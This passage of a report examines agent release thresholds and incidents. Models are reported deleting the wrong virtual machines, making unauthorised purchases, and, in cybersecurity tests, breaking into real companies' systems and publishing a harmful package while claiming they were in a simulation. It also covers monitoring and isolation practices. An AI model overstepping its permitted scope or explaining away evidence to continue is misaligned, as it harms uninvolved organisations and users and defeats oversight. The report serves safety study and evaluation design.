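Astra had fewer flags than Sol at every severity level where either had any, so nobody had to weigh one level against another. The decision is harder if a new model reduces minor misbehaviour from 15% of tasks to 10% but raises serious misbehaviour from 0.05% to 0.10%. In 100,000 tasks, that is 5,000 fewer minor failures and 50 more serious ones. The new model carries less operational risk only if a serious failure is less than 100 times as bad as a minor one. If a minor failure wastes five minutes of a user's time, the break-even point is a serious failure that wastes about eight hours, and losing a home directory could easily waste more.

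OpenAI knew before the file deletions that Sol was more prone to serious misbehaviour than its predecessor. In Sol's system card, OpenAI reported that it had used a simulation to forecast more level 3 actions than with GPT-5.5, and had found an increase of similar size when it monitored its own staff's use. In one case, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find them, it ran a destructive cleanup on three others. OpenAI released the model anyway, writing that the absolute rates remained low and advising users to supervise long tasks.

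The forecast was right about the direction of change, but "low" is not a threshold. At the rate OpenAI later measured for Sol, a million tasks a day would include about 1,350 serious actions if customers' tasks resembled those of employees. A developer could instead set a limit before seeing the results. If the limit for level 3 were 0.1% of tasks, Astra would have passed because its 95% confidence interval ends at 0.088%, and Sol would have failed because its interval starts at 0.106%. The choice of limit also determines how large the test must be. With a tenth as many tasks and three flags, Astra's interval would have extended to 0.16%, too high to show that it met the limit.

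A single limit for level 3 would still treat very different actions alike. An owner can revoke excessive permissions in a minute but can't restore deleted files that had no backup. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and requiring human review for high-impact or irreversible ones. Developers could apply the same distinction to releases by setting a much stricter limit for irreversible harm and not letting improvements elsewhere make up for exceeding it.

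They could also restrict where an agent may work, much as Waymo restricts where its cars may drive. In a deliberately difficult test with office software, OpenAI found that Sol caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, in 18.8% of cases. Instructions about when to ask for the user's approval reduced this to 8.0%. For Astra, the same instructions made little difference (3.4% and 3.0%). A release decision should therefore rest on tests of the product with its normal safeguards, but also account for users who will switch those safeguards off, as many of those who lost files seem to have done.

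### Cybersecurity tests that reached real companies

Simulated tools can't damage anything outside the test, but cybersecurity tests often run real software on real machines, so they are safe only if those machines are properly isolated. Developers use these tests to learn how much a model could help an attacker. In a typical test, the model has to break into a target computer and find a hidden piece of information.

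In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had got around the controls meant to keep such a test off the internet. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. In all four, the prompts had told the model it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. One outside company had built all the test environments.

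| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Made its target unreachable by accident, failed to end the task, then entered an outsider's system | Almost never considered that the system might belong to an outsider |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, in four runs | Identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise |
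| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Entered an unrelated company's system | Stopped after concluding that the company was real |

The three incidents from July involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those searched. That rate would be excellent for many kinds of error, but these errors harmed organisations that had no part in the test. The two that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. The first search missed some runs with internet access, but a wider search of about 481 million records found no further cases of similar severity.

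### How the explanation changed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude had repeatedly said that it was in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in its more thorough assessment of 9 September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It instead blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue.

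Experiments supported the change. Researchers altered the evidence and restarted the models partway through the incidents. Clearer signs that the internet was real had little effect on Mythos 5 unless they were unambiguous. Opus 4.7 also ignored such signs but responded to signs that it lacked permission.

| Evidence added for Opus 4.7 | Runs in which it acted on the real target |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
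| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| An explicit instruction that access was prohibited | 0% |

Anthropic was assessing its own models, but the new explanation reflects worse on them than the old one did, which makes it more credible. METR, an independent evaluator, agreed to investigate all four incidents.

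Anthropic's tests before release had shown no sign of misbehaviour this severe. None included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since built one with simulated tools. In it, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates probably overstate the risk in ordinary use, because the model running the simulation tries to provoke misbehaviour. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the test can't show what they would do on a real network.

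### New rules for realistic tests

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for the company's own cybersecurity tests and for outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced safeguards.

| What went wrong | New practice |
|---|---|
| Both companies wrongly thought the environment was sealed | Verify the isolation before every evaluation, and have the model look for weaknesses under close supervision |
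| Some targets were unreachable | Confirm beforehand that the task can be solved |
| Prompts made a false claim about internet access and set no limits on where to search | List permitted targets and actions, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") |
| Most checks took place after the tests, on a sample of runs | Monitor runs live, and stop any that leave the permitted scope |
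| Safety depended mainly on one layer, the set-up of the environment | Use several layers, so that one mistake is not enough |

Independent evidence supports giving agents clear limits. OpenAI reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in which other models simulated every tool. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not specify whether internet use was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected Astra's actions.

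Real users often forget to state limits on what an agent may do, so a test that always states them can't show how the agent behaves without them. Simulated tools are a safer way to study that behavior. For tests of unreleased models that need the real internet, Anthropic will work with outside testers to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its permitted scope.
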